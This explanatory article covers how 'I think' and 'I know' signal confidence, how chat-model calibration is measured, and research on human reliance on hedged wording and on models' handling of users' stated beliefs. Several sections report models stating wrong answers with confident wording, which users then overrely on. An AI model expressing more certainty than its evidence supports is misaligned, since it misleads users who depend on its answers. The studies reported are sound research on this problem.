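# How AI chat models can learn the difference between "I think" and "I know"

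## The meaning of "I think" and "I know", and what calibration is

Chat models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are AI systems that answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary sentences. The wording of a sentence signals how much a listener should rely on the information in it. Someone who says "I think it's Tuesday" is asking the listener to rely on it less than someone who says "I know it's Tuesday". Researchers study whether chat models register this signal in users' messages, and whether the confidence a model expresses corresponds to anything measurable inside the model.

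An epistemic marker is a word or phrase that shows how sure a speaker is of a claim, or what the claim is based on. A hedge, such as "I think" or "possibly", weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim. A strengthener, such as "I'm certain" or "definitely", strengthens it. A plain statement is a claim with no marker, such as "It's Nouakchott" in reply to a question about the capital of Mauritania.

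### Why "know" is factive and "think" is not

Linguists call "know" a factive verb because using it takes for granted that the claim that follows it is true. "I know the shop is open, but I may be wrong" sounds odd, while "I think the shop is open, but I may be wrong" is ordinary. The clash is stronger when the sentence is about somebody else. "She knows the shop is open, but it's shut" sounds like a contradiction, while "She thinks the shop is open, but it's shut" describes a common mistake. "Think" and "believe" are not factive, although *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people and language models express doubt, mistakenly lists both as factive.

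A second test is to negate the sentence, since what a speaker takes for granted usually survives negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the example "Vader didn't know that Luke was alive", which implies that Luke was alive. With "think" in place of "know", the sentence no longer implies this. There is an exception in the first person. An American general who said "I don't know that Mullah Omar is alive" wasn't presupposing that Omar was alive, since anyone who presupposed it would have to know it. *Factive Presupposition and the Truth Condition on Knowledge* (Hazlett, 2012) treats the effect as a presupposition that context can cancel, and denies that it supports the traditional view that knowledge requires truth. Even on this account, the presupposition holds unless something cancels it. So a reply that grants a user's "I believe that p" can still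 dispute p, whereas a reply that grants "I know that p" has normally granted p as well.

In 1946, the philosopher J. L. Austin explained the clash differently, in terms of what speakers owe their listeners. *‘When you (say you) know, you can’t be wrong’* (Vaccarino Bremner, 2020) quotes his comparison of "I know it is so, but I may be wrong" to "I promise I will, but I may fail". Critics have attacked the comparison for decades, because saying "I promise" makes a promise but saying "I know" does not make anyone know. Vaccarino Bremner replies that Austin was describing the commitment a speaker takes on, which stands whether or not the speaker turns out to be right. Austin added that you can say "I know" despite being fallible in general, unless you have "some concrete reason to suppose that you may be mistaken" in the case at hand. By that standard, the fact that every chat model makes errors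 is no reason to hedge any particular answer.

### "I think" as a signal

*Parenthetical verbs* (Urmson, 1952) argues that "I think" is most often used to tell the listener how to take a claim, rather than to report on the speaker's mind. Urmson identified a group of verbs that, in the first person present, can come before, within or after a claim, as in "I suppose the house is old", "The house is, I suppose, old" and "The house is old, I suppose". According to *grice and urmson 27* (Speranza, 2012), a blog post that follows the essay nearly line by line, these verbs prepare the listener for the claim. "I regret" warns of bad news, and "I conclude" places a claim within an argument. "Know", "believe", "suspect" and "guess" indicate how good the speaker's evidence is, in order from strongest to weakest.

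In Urmson's example, a traveller choosing a road says "I think this is the right road". The traveller is claiming that it is the right road, but also warning that the choice rests on next to no information. Saying "I know" would signal that the traveller had all the evidence anyone could need. Adverbs can give similar signals, with "certainly" roughly matching "I know" and "probably" matching "I believe". On Urmson's account, even someone who says "I guess" is weakly claiming that the statement is true and that there is some basis for it. Because hedged answers still make claims, researchers can mark them right or wrong.

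### What a plain statement already claims

"Know" fits awkwardly into Urmson's group. Benton and van Elswyk (2020) observe in *Hedged Assertion* that "Jane left the party, I think" is fine, but "Jane left the party, I know" sounds redundant. A natural explanation is that saying "Jane left the party" already presents the speaker as knowing it, as the knowledge norm of assertion predicts. In the philosopher Timothy Williamson's formulation, one must assert that p only if one knows that p.

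The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* collects the evidence for the norm:

- "How do you know?" is a fair response to a plain statement, even though the speaker never mentioned knowing anything.
- People who cannot answer "Is John in his office?" reply "I don't know", though the question was about John.
- "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, yet it could be true.
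- Many people object to a flat "that ticket will lose" before a lottery draw, however long the odds.

The lottery case is the most awkward for a chat model because it suggests that even a very high probability may not justify a plain statement.

Hedges behave as expected from the norm. Benton and van Elswyk find nothing wrong with "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did", but they find it very odd to follow the same hedge with "indeed, I know that she did". They conclude that a hedge conveys that the speaker does not know.

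Many philosophers think the norm is too strict. A speaker with excellent evidence who happens to be wrong seems to have done nothing improper, and defenders of the norm have to call this an excusable breach. Some rival norms require only that the claim be true, or that it be reasonable to believe. Another requires certainty, which is stricter still, and others let the standard vary with context. The choice of norm affects how much evidence a plain statement needs, but it makes little difference to the ordering, in which a plain statement commits the speaker to more than a hedged one does.

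A model with an answer can therefore hedge it, state it plainly, strengthen it or decline to give it. If the knowledge norm holds, stating an answer plainly presents it as known. A model that never uses a marker would then present everything it writes as known, and "I'm certain" could add only emphasis to a plain statement.

### Three uses of "I think"

Whether "I think" expresses doubt depends partly on the conversation around it. In an example from the essay *Hedged testimony*, someone asks which dog splooted (lay flat with its legs splayed) and gets the reply "I think the corgi splooted". The question was about the dogs, so "I think" is a hedge. If the question had been "What's your view?", the same words would report the speaker's view.

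In matters of taste, "I think" marks an opinion. Someone who says "I think the ending is weak" may have no doubts, and the claim can't be checked against a correct answer. People also say "I think" to be polite. An employee who tells a manager "I think you may have misread this paragraph" may be certain, with the paragraph in front of them. Ulmer and colleagues cite findings that people hedge more when they address someone of higher status, and that hedging also protects the speaker from blame if the claim turns out false. Counting each "I think" in human text as a sign of doubt would therefore overstate how unsure the writers were, and language models learn from this text.

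English speakers can also name the source of a claim, with "reportedly" or "I read that". Some languages have grammar that requires speakers to indicate the source. Verb endings in Tuyuca, a language of the north-western Amazon, distinguish what the speaker saw, perceived by another sense, inferred from traces, heard from others or assumes. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) used linguists' classifications of such expressions to test language models with controlled stories. It found that the models' ability to produce fitting expressions was limited and not robust.

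### How a chat model is built, and how to estimate its confidence

A chat model is a large neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers usually train it in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the weights to give more probability to the token that came next. Nothing at this stage checks whether the text is true. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on example conversations that show the kind of answer they want. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring procedure gives each a reward, which may be based on human preferences or an automatic check, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can both change how often the model hedges.

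Internal confidence is how strongly the model favours an answer. The most direct estimate uses the token probabilities. Asked for the capital of Mauritania, a model might put 0.8 on the first token of "Nouakchott" and spread the rest over other continuations. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. However, these are probabilities of exact strings, not of meanings. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) gives the example of a model that divides its probability between "Honolulu, Hawaii" and "Hawaii" as Barack Obama's birthplace. Each string looks doubtful on its own, even though the two answers don't conflict.

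Sampling consistency gets round this. Chat models normally pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can draw different answers on different tries. Yona and colleagues take the model's answer A, draw *k* = 20 further answers, and have a second language model judge which of them contradict A. Then

confidence in A = 1 − (number of contradicting answers ÷ *k*).

If 5 of the 20 samples name another city, the confidence is 0.75. On 100 examples, the judge's scores had a 0.97 correlation with scores from the researchers' own labels. The judge's instructions treat an evasive reply as "no contradiction", so a model that often dodges a question can score as more confident than it is. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to longer answers. The judge decides whether each sample supports each claim, and an undecided verdict counts as half. *MetaFaith* also kept to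 20 samples, because earlier work had found little gain from drawing more.

Sampling consistency measures how stable an answer is. A falsehood that the model has learned thoroughly will turn up in all twenty samples.

### Factual and faithful calibration

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that most work on calibration compares confidence with correctness. A model is factually calibrated if its claims are right as often as its expressed confidence implies, so claims made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A model is faithfully calibrated if its expressed confidence matches its internal confidence, regardless of whether the answer is right.

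Suppose a model learned its geography from a single error-filled almanac. Researchers ask it 100 questions about capital cities, repeating each one many times. Its answers never vary, so its internal confidence is 1.0, but only 60 of the 100 are right. If the model says "I'm 60% sure" with every answer, it is factually calibrated but unfaithful. Saying "I'm certain" every time would be faithful, but its expressed confidence would exceed its accuracy by 40 percentage points.

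Yona and colleagues prefer the faithful standard, partly because of a similar thought experiment. If a model has absorbed falsehoods from conspiracy channels, hedging them would misrepresent its internal state. They also point out that a model unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones can reach factual calibration only by hedging everything equally, which doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Both points are fair, but a user who reads "I'm certain" a hundred times and gets forty wrong capitals doesn't benefit from the model's faithfulness. The two standards agree when the model's internal confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, because faithful wording is then also factually calibrated.

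Faithfulness also depends on whose interpretation of the words is used. Researchers usually judge it by decisiveness, or how certain a sentence sounds to a human reader on a scale from 0 to 1. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) considers a weaker requirement, under which a model could use "perhaps" for answers it strongly favours, as long as it always does so.

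Several numbers summarise how well confidence matches correctness. The standard one, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), is expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for none.

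The table applies them to the almanac model's two policies and to a second model. The second model also gets 60 of 100 answers right, but it gives 90% confidence for 50 answers (45 right) and 30% for the other 50 (15 right).

| Expressed confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 100% on every answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
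| 90% on half, 30% on half | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

Expected calibration error does not distinguish the first row from the third, though only the third would help a user decide what to look up. AUROC does distinguish them, but it depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving all of them would ruin the second model's calibration and leave its AUROC at 0.81.

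## How hedged and confident wording changes what people believe

Calibrated wording is useful only if people act on it, for example by checking the doubtful answers that a model marks with "I think". Most people do treat such phrases as a warning, and they begin to do so at about age four. How much they discount a hedged claim depends on the phrase, the language and the listener.

### How children learn the contrast

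In 1989, the psychologists Moore, Bryant and Furrow tested whether children aged three to eight take "know" to be more certain than "think", and "think" to be more certain than "guess". The children had to find a hidden object using statements that contained these verbs. In the version Howard, Mayeux and Naigles describe in *Conversational correlates of children's acquisition of mental verbs* (2008), an experimenter tells the child that a sticker is in one of two coloured boxes. A cow puppet says "I think it's in the blue box", a cat puppet says "I know it's in the yellow box", and the child picks a box. The verbs, puppets and colours are swapped between trials, so a child who ignores the verbs will be right about half the time.

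According to Howard and colleagues, the three-year-olds in the 1989 study did no better than chance at telling "know" from "think". The four-year-olds beat chance but still made mistakes, and Matsui and Miura (2009) give the same ages for the change. Children did not reliably treat "think" as more certain than "guess" until they were eight.

Young children may find it hard to tell "think" from "know" partly because adults often say "I think" when they have no doubt, as in "I think it's time for your nap." Howard and colleagues tested 60 three- and four-year-olds and filmed each one with their mother for half an hour. Among the three-year-olds, those who didn't go to preschool were better at telling the verbs apart, and their mothers used this confident "think" less often. Their mothers also asked more questions, so the study can't isolate the effect of "think". But an earlier small study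 by Naigles had a similar result. Children who had watched a television show full of confident uses of "think" did worse on such tests than children who hadn't.

### The numbers adults attach to hedges

Adults can order phrases like "I think" and "I know" by how confident they sound without much trouble. Wesson and Pulford (2009), in *Verbal expressions of confidence and doubt*, asked 96 British participants to rate 30 phrases on a seven-point scale, and ranked them by average rating. Nine of the 30 sounded less confident in the past tense than in the present.

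*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 articles from 1967 to 2018 on the percentages people assign to phrases about probability, and calculated averages for the 35 phrases that at least four of the articles covered. The averages run from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50% and "reasonably possible" at 62%. They stop short of 0% and 100%, probably because any other answer can only pull the average towards the middle.

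Estimates vary widely around these averages. In a 1989 study by Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, estimates for "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%. Vogel and colleagues found that, for 29 of the 35 phrases, the studies differed by more than chance would explain. However, each person tends to use the phrases consistently, and people largely agree on how to order them from least to most likely. British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 phrases in much the same way but gave them quite different numbers. Most people don't realise that others read the phrases differently.

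Readers will therefore probably take "very likely" as stronger than "likely", but a particular reader may not take "likely" to mean 70%. This also limits measures of faithful calibration, because a model whose wording perfectly matched its internal confidence for a typical reader would still mislead readers who interpret the words differently.

The 35 phrases don't include "I think" or "I know". Ervin and Nguyen (2024) compared "think", "believe" and "know" in an experiment presented as a conference poster. They found that hedging verbs lowered participants' ratings of a statement and strengthening verbs raised them.

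### When "certain" sounds less certain than a plain statement

Lists that rank words by how much certainty they express put "certain" near the top, but they leave out the plain statement, which has no such word. Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, ran nine studies with 2,784 participants to compare the two. In the first, participants imagined two men in a pub giving driving distances. Alfred says "The distance from Teeford to Upchester is 50 miles", while Bruno says he is certain that the distance to another town is 50 miles. Of the participants who compared them, 58% thought Alfred was more confident.

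That is only a modest majority, but participants in the later studies also often judged claims marked "certain" to be less trustworthy than plain ones. Teigen and Juanchich offer two explanations. The first is that nobody says "I am certain it is raining" unless someone has questioned it, so the marker suggests a dispute. The second is that the marker implies the speaker has made a judgement, whereas a plain statement seems to report a fact. They also found that "it is certain" came across as more accurate than "I am certain", which fits the second explanation.

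Adding the word "certain" can also make a number vaguer. Most participants took "200 lives will be saved" to mean exactly 200, but "it is certain that 200 will be saved" could mean anything from 200 to 600, because 200 might be only the guaranteed minimum.

Far from merely adding emphasis to a plain statement, then, a strengthener can sometimes weaken it.

### The confidence heuristic

Listeners who can't check a claim often judge it by how confident the speaker sounds, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Paul Price and Eric Stone published the best-known evidence for it in 2004. According to Wake Forest University, where Stone worked, their experiments used two fictional financial advisers who gave probability estimates for 24 fictional stocks. One adviser's estimates were moderate and well calibrated, while the other's were extreme and overconfident. Participants could see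 how the estimates had turned out, and 74% still preferred the overconfident adviser.

Price and Stone's explanation is that people assume a confident adviser predicts the right outcome more often. Two advisers who put a stock's chances of rising at 70% and 95% are both predicting a rise, so they will be either both right or both wrong. Participants still credited the more extreme adviser with more correct judgements.

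The heuristic of trusting confident people makes sense when their confidence comes from knowledge. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) had pairs of participants confer and then identify a target for money, but gave strong information to only one member of each pair. When the task was to identify faces, the results supported the idea that the better-informed partner was more confident and therefore more persuasive. But the partners shared the winnings, so they had no reason to bluff. *Trust is a two way street*, a paper on what makes advisers persuasive, notes that people use the heuristic even though the link between confidence and accuracy is weak or absent.

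People rely more on an adviser's confidence when they have no answer of their own. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) gave participants advisers who differed in confidence. Participants went with the more confident adviser 63% of the time if they had already chosen an answer, and 90% of the time if they had to depend entirely on the advice. Many people who ask a chat model a question also depend entirely on its answer.

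Tenney and colleagues found in 2007 that confident speakers lose credibility once listeners learn of their errors. This seems to conflict with Price and Stone, whose participants also had feedback. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) suspected that the results differed because checking was easier in Tenney's study. A single confident mistake is easy to notice, but comparing 24 percentages with 24 outcomes is tedious. In their own experiments, which paid participants for accuracy, confident advisers again lost credibility when their errors were exposed. Users of chat models won't discover such errors if they never check the answers.

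The size of the heuristic's effect is in some doubt. FORRT's *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, an entry in an atlas of replications, summarises a 2024 study by Løhre and colleagues in which expressing certainty made experts slightly more persuasive, by 0.28 standard deviations. The effect for non-experts was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. The study was designed to replicate an earlier finding that sources persuade more when their certainty doesn't match their expertise, but it found no sign of this.

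In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that people who tend to think reflectively rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation left little room for doubt.

### How far people rely on a chat model's wording

There is evidence that people pay attention to a machine's "I think" when deciding whether to rely on its answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people in the United States to play a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries, such as Palau, with an AI agent called Marvin. Participants saw each question with only the opening words of Marvin's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. Each participant made 106 of these choices.

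On average, they relied on 89% of answers that opened with a strengthener, 86% of plain statements and 9.5% of hedged answers. The last figure comes mostly from emphatic hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Single phrases varied a good deal:

| Opening of the answer | Participants who relied on it |
| --- | --- |
| "I know it's" | 100% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
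| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |

With 25 participants, each person accounts for four percentage points, so the gap between "I believe" and "I think" is only five people and may be due to chance. The gap between "I know" and "I think" is 14 people, which is hard to attribute to chance. Participants were almost evenly split on whether to check after reading "I think", so a model that uses the phrase can't predict whether a given user will check.

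The figure for plain statements matters most in practice, because the models that Zhou and colleagues tested rarely expressed confidence or doubt unless a prompt asked them to. People took a plain answer as a confident one, just as they would from a person. A model's confident tone may come more from its training than from its evidence, since the human annotators whose preferences shape that training tend to rate hedged answers lower.

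Teigen and Juanchich reported a penalty for saying "certain", but Zhou and colleagues did not find one, since participants in their study relied on strengtheners and plain statements about equally. However, Teigen and Juanchich's participants compared two speakers, while Zhou and colleagues' participants judged one answer at a time.

This experiment measured only reliance. Participants saw no answer, so they couldn't be right or wrong and had only the wording to judge by. Real users see the whole answer and may know something about the subject, so the wording probably influences them less.

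### Hedges in other languages

Linguists have found that Japanese speakers routinely use hedges like "I think" and "maybe", while German and Mandarin speakers use more strengtheners (words that express certainty). *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested whether models follow these norms and whether readers adjust for them.

Researchers gave three models from 2024 (GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1) the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, with example answers that prompted the models to include markers of confidence or doubt. The models followed each language's norms. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's markers were hedges. In Mandarin, 80% were strengtheners, compared with 42% in English. Strongly worded answers were often wrong, including 15% of GPT-4o's and 49% of the smaller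 Llama model's across the five languages.

For the human half of the study, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few hedges in it. Each participant saw 30 geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, again with only the start of each answer, and chose whether to rely on it. Comparing each person's choices across the two languages rules out the explanation that, say, Japanese speakers are more trusting.

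The same people relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. A routine hedge is weak evidence of doubt, and readers seem to discount it. The extra hedges in GPT-4o's Japanese answers therefore did little to protect readers from overreliance. People also relied more on answers with strengtheners in Japanese.

Rathi and colleagues combine the two halves into a single figure, which they call overreliance risk:

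overreliance risk = share of strengthened answers that people rely on × share of strengthened answers that are wrong.

The formula gives about 11.7% (0.789 × 0.149) for GPT-4o in Japanese, compared with 7.5% in English, 8.7% in French and 9.6% in German. These figures are less reliable than the within-person result. The formula assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. That had to be true in the experiment, which showed no answers, but it may not be true elsewhere. The formula also combines error rates from exam questions with reliance rates from geography trivia. And the English reliance rate is an average over all three bilingual groups, so comparing it with the Japanese rate partly compares different people.

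A hedge may need to be stronger in a language where people routinely hedge to be polite. If a developer tunes a model's hedges on English readers and then translates them, the translated hedges will convey the wrong amount of caution.

### Whether hedges make users more accurate

If hedges make people rely less on right and wrong answers alike, users end up less trusting but no better informed. Zhou and colleagues tested this with three further groups of 25, who played 50 rounds with feedback after each one. Players gained 1 point for relying on a right answer from Marvin, lost 1 for relying on a wrong one, and got 0 for looking the answer up.

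If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, relying on it earns *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so relying on it gains points on average only when *p* is above 0.5. Because half of Marvin's answers were wrong, a player who always or never relied on him would finish with zero points, and could finish above zero only by using his wording to decide when to rely on him.

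Suppose people rely on 90% of plain answers and 10% of hedged ones, close to the rates in the first experiment, and a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right.

| Which answers the model hedges | Right answers relied on | Wrong answers relied on | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Half, at random | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| All 50 wrong ones | 45 | 5 | +40 |

Hedging at random reduces the number of answers users rely on from 90 to 50 out of 100, without improving their score. With a more accurate model, it lowers their score. If 80 of the 100 answers are right, users score 54 when no answers are hedged and 30 when half are hedged at random.

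In the calibrated version of the game, Marvin used strengtheners for right answers and hedges for wrong ones. Players learned the pattern within about 20 rounds, and from then on they relied on 99% of strengthened answers and about 1% of hedged ones. Over the whole game, 97% of their decisions were correct. So hedges can make people more accurate, at least when they match the errors perfectly, which no real model's hedges do.

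The other two versions had five mismatches between wording and accuracy in the first 20 rounds, then perfect calibration for the remaining 30. In the overconfident version, Marvin used strengtheners with five wrong answers, and players relied on those answers 73% of the time. In the underconfident version, he hedged five right answers.

| Version of the game | Correct decisions in the first 20 rounds | Correct decisions in the last 30 rounds |
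| --- | --- | --- |
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

Needless hedges hurt players' scores more than confident errors did at first, but those players recovered completely. Players who had seen confident errors were still doing worse 30 rounds later, even though Marvin had stopped making them. They had also started to rely on hedged answers a little more often (9% of the time, against 3%), as if the false strengtheners had made all of his wording less informative. This fits the finding that exposed errors damage a confident speaker's credibility, and it suggests that the damage can outlast the errors. However, the groups were small, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to keep out spammers, which will have raised the scores.

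More detailed signals of uncertainty don't necessarily help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which people made decisions with a language model's help. The researchers varied whether the signs of uncertainty applied to single tokens, to relations within the answer, or to the whole answer. They measured how often people agreed with the AI, how much they checked elsewhere, and how confident they were in their final answers.

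Token-level signals made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at detecting its errors. Signals about the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Signals about relations also did this, and led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. When a model flags its own weak points, users may feel that the checking is already done.

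## How models interpret a user's "I think" and "I know"

Users also hedge. Suppose someone writes to a chat model, "I think Nouadhibou is the capital of Mauritania." Nouadhibou is the country's second-largest city, not its capital, but the user does believe the claim. To interpret the message well, a model has to recognise that the user believes this without being sure, and decide how much weight to give the claim in its own answer. A model can do one and fail at the other. It might name the right city without recognising that the user believed otherwise, or recognise the belief and then plan the user's trip as if it were true.

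### Acknowledging a false belief

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced the main test of whether models recognise what users believe. The benchmark, KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), applies 13 tasks to 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false, which gives 13,000 questions. Some tasks ask whether a statement is true, and others ask whether somebody believes it. One of the simplest is "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", where p is the statement. The model can answer yes, no or undeterminable. The right answer is always yes, because the user has just stated the belief.

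GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, got 98.2% of these questions right when p was true, but only 64.4% when p was false.

The study covered 24 models by the time *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in November 2025. Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), reports averages close to GPT-4o's result. Models released from GPT-4o onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. Yet when asked directly whether statements were true, the newer models were right about 91% of the time for both true and false statements.

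The newer models also had little trouble with other people's false beliefs. When the sentence was "Mary believes that p", their accuracy fell by only 1.6% if p was false, compared with 15.5% for the older models. So the newer models can handle the verb "believe", but they have difficulty when the believer is the user. According to Nature Asia, the models corrected the user instead of acknowledging the belief. Developers want models to correct users' mistakes, and a habit of doing so would explain why the models have more trouble with a user's false beliefs than with Mary's.

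James Zou, who led the study with Mirac Suzgun, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. The model explains that the 10% figure is a myth instead of saying what the user believes. This concerns Zou because good advice, particularly in medicine, depends on knowing what the other person thinks. He was surprised that models designed for step-by-step reasoning still had the problem.

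Some press coverage got the finding backwards. The summary at the top of Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* states that the models "failed to correct the false belief", while the press release beneath it describes them correcting users too readily. Science Media Centre Spain's headline, that language models "fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs", is easy to misread in the same way. A model that replies "no, that's a myth" has identified the error but hasn't answered the question, which was about what the user believes.

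"Do I believe that p?" is an odd question, though, and someone who asked it might well want to know whether p is true. The multiple-choice format also makes the model pick one answer, while in an ordinary conversation it could say both that the user believes the 10% figure and that the figure is wrong. KaBLE scores therefore don't show how often models mishandle beliefs in everyday use.

### "I know" followed by a falsehood

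Another KaBLE task opens with "I know that p" and asks whether p is true. When p is true, the answer is yes. When p is false, Suzgun and colleagues do not set a right answer, because the premise undermines itself. A reader who accepts the user's sentence would answer yes, since people can only know what is true, while one who checks p would answer no. A third might notice that the user's sentence can't be true and choose "undeterminable".

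These cases can't be scored like the belief questions, so they reveal little about whether a model treats "know" differently from "believe". A pair of questions would test this more directly. If a user says "I know that p" and p is false, the model should answer yes to "Do I believe that p?" and no to "Do I know that p?", at least on the traditional view that knowledge requires truth.

### Eighteen ways to state a belief

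In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) reran KaBLE's "Do I believe that p?" task with 18 different expressions, including "I think", "I suppose", "I was told", "I read online", "I don't believe" and "I am 60% confident". Each question repeated the user's expression, as in "I suppose that p. Do I suppose that p?", so the right answer was still yes. They tested ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families.

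The main measure was the gap between a model's accuracy when p was true and when p was false. A positive gap means the model was worse at acknowledging false beliefs than true ones.

| Expression | Average gap (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| "I vaguely remember" | +50 |
| "I am certain" | +49 |
| "I believe" | +28 |
| "I seriously doubt" | −14 |

The two largest gaps are for "vaguely remember", one of the weakest expressions, and "certain", one of the strongest, so the gap doesn't simply grow or shrink with how sure the user sounds. Some of the models' apparent errors on "vaguely remember" may be defensible. "Remember" is factive, like "know", so there's a case for telling a user that they can't remember something that never happened. That defense doesn't apply to "certain", since people can be certain of falsehoods.

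The negative gap for "I seriously doubt" is the most informative of the four. A model that ignores the question and checks p instead will be inclined to answer no when p is true, because doubting it is a mistake, and yes when p is false, because the doubt is justified. So if models are fact-checking, the gap should change sign when the user expresses doubt, and it did.

Six of the expressions gave a percentage. Among the five largest models, accuracy never fell below 73% when the stated confidence was between 0% and 80%, and was usually above 90%. At "100% confident", accuracy on false claims dropped by 18 to 48 percentage points, depending on the model, while accuracy on true claims barely changed. One possible reason is that "I am 60% confident that p" is plainly about the speaker, whereas "I am 100% confident that p" is close to stating p, which may prompt the model to check whether p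 is true.

"Know" was not among the 18 expressions. The results for "certain" and "100% confident" suggest that "know" would also trigger fact-checking, but using it with a false claim would have raised the same scoring problem.

### Answering the wrong question

Nguyen and Salim conclude that models can report beliefs but confuse doing so with checking a claim. They offer three kinds of evidence.

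The researchers first looked at the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. A second model sorted 9,000 samples by strategy, and its labels agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own. In 43% of the samples, the model mainly checked the facts. In one of these, a user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B pointed out that it was Urban II and that the rulers were Muslim, and then answered no. When the claim was false, samples that checked facts reached the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. This is only a correlation, since an unusual claim might both prompt a check and make the question harder.

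The researchers then changed the instructions. The table gives accuracy on false claims, averaged over ten models and four expressions ("believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain").

| Instruction added to the question | Accuracy on false claims |
| --- | --- |
| None | 48.3% |
| Must check the facts | 37.2% |
| May check the facts | 56.8% |
| Must not check the facts | 80.7% |

Adding a sentence to the prompt that banned checking the facts raised accuracy by 32 points. Some of that gain probably came from clarifying the question, because all three instructions also mentioned that it was about the user's stated belief. The instruction that allowed checking the facts raised accuracy by 8.5 points, which is a rough estimate of the clarification's effect. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the ban.

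The averages hide large differences between models. These are the scores for "I believe":

| Model | True claims | False claims | False claims, fact-checking forbidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 25% | 66% |

Two of these models hardly have the problem. The Qwen model fits the researchers' diagnosis almost perfectly, since it failed two-thirds of the time and recovered when told what to do. The smallest Llama model fits it less well. It got most questions wrong even when the user's belief was true, so it probably does lack some of the ability.

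One weakness of the design is that the right answer was always yes. The researchers shuffled the order of the options and found that position made little difference, but a model that had only become more agreeable under the new instruction would also have scored well. Questions whose right answer is no, such as "I believe that p. Do I not believe that p?", would show whether that had happened. Nguyen and Salim leave such questions to future work.

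Their third line of evidence does have a control for agreeableness. It concerns attention, the mechanism by which a language model, while processing one token, draws on earlier ones. Each earlier token *j* gets a score *s*ⱼ, and its share of the attention is

exp(*s*ⱼ) ÷ the sum of exp(*s*) over all the available tokens.

In all ten models, the words of a false claim received a larger share when the model then answered wrongly. The difference was statistically significant in nine of them, even after the researchers controlled for the claim's length. In Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, the share was 7.1% before wrong answers and 3.8% before right ones.

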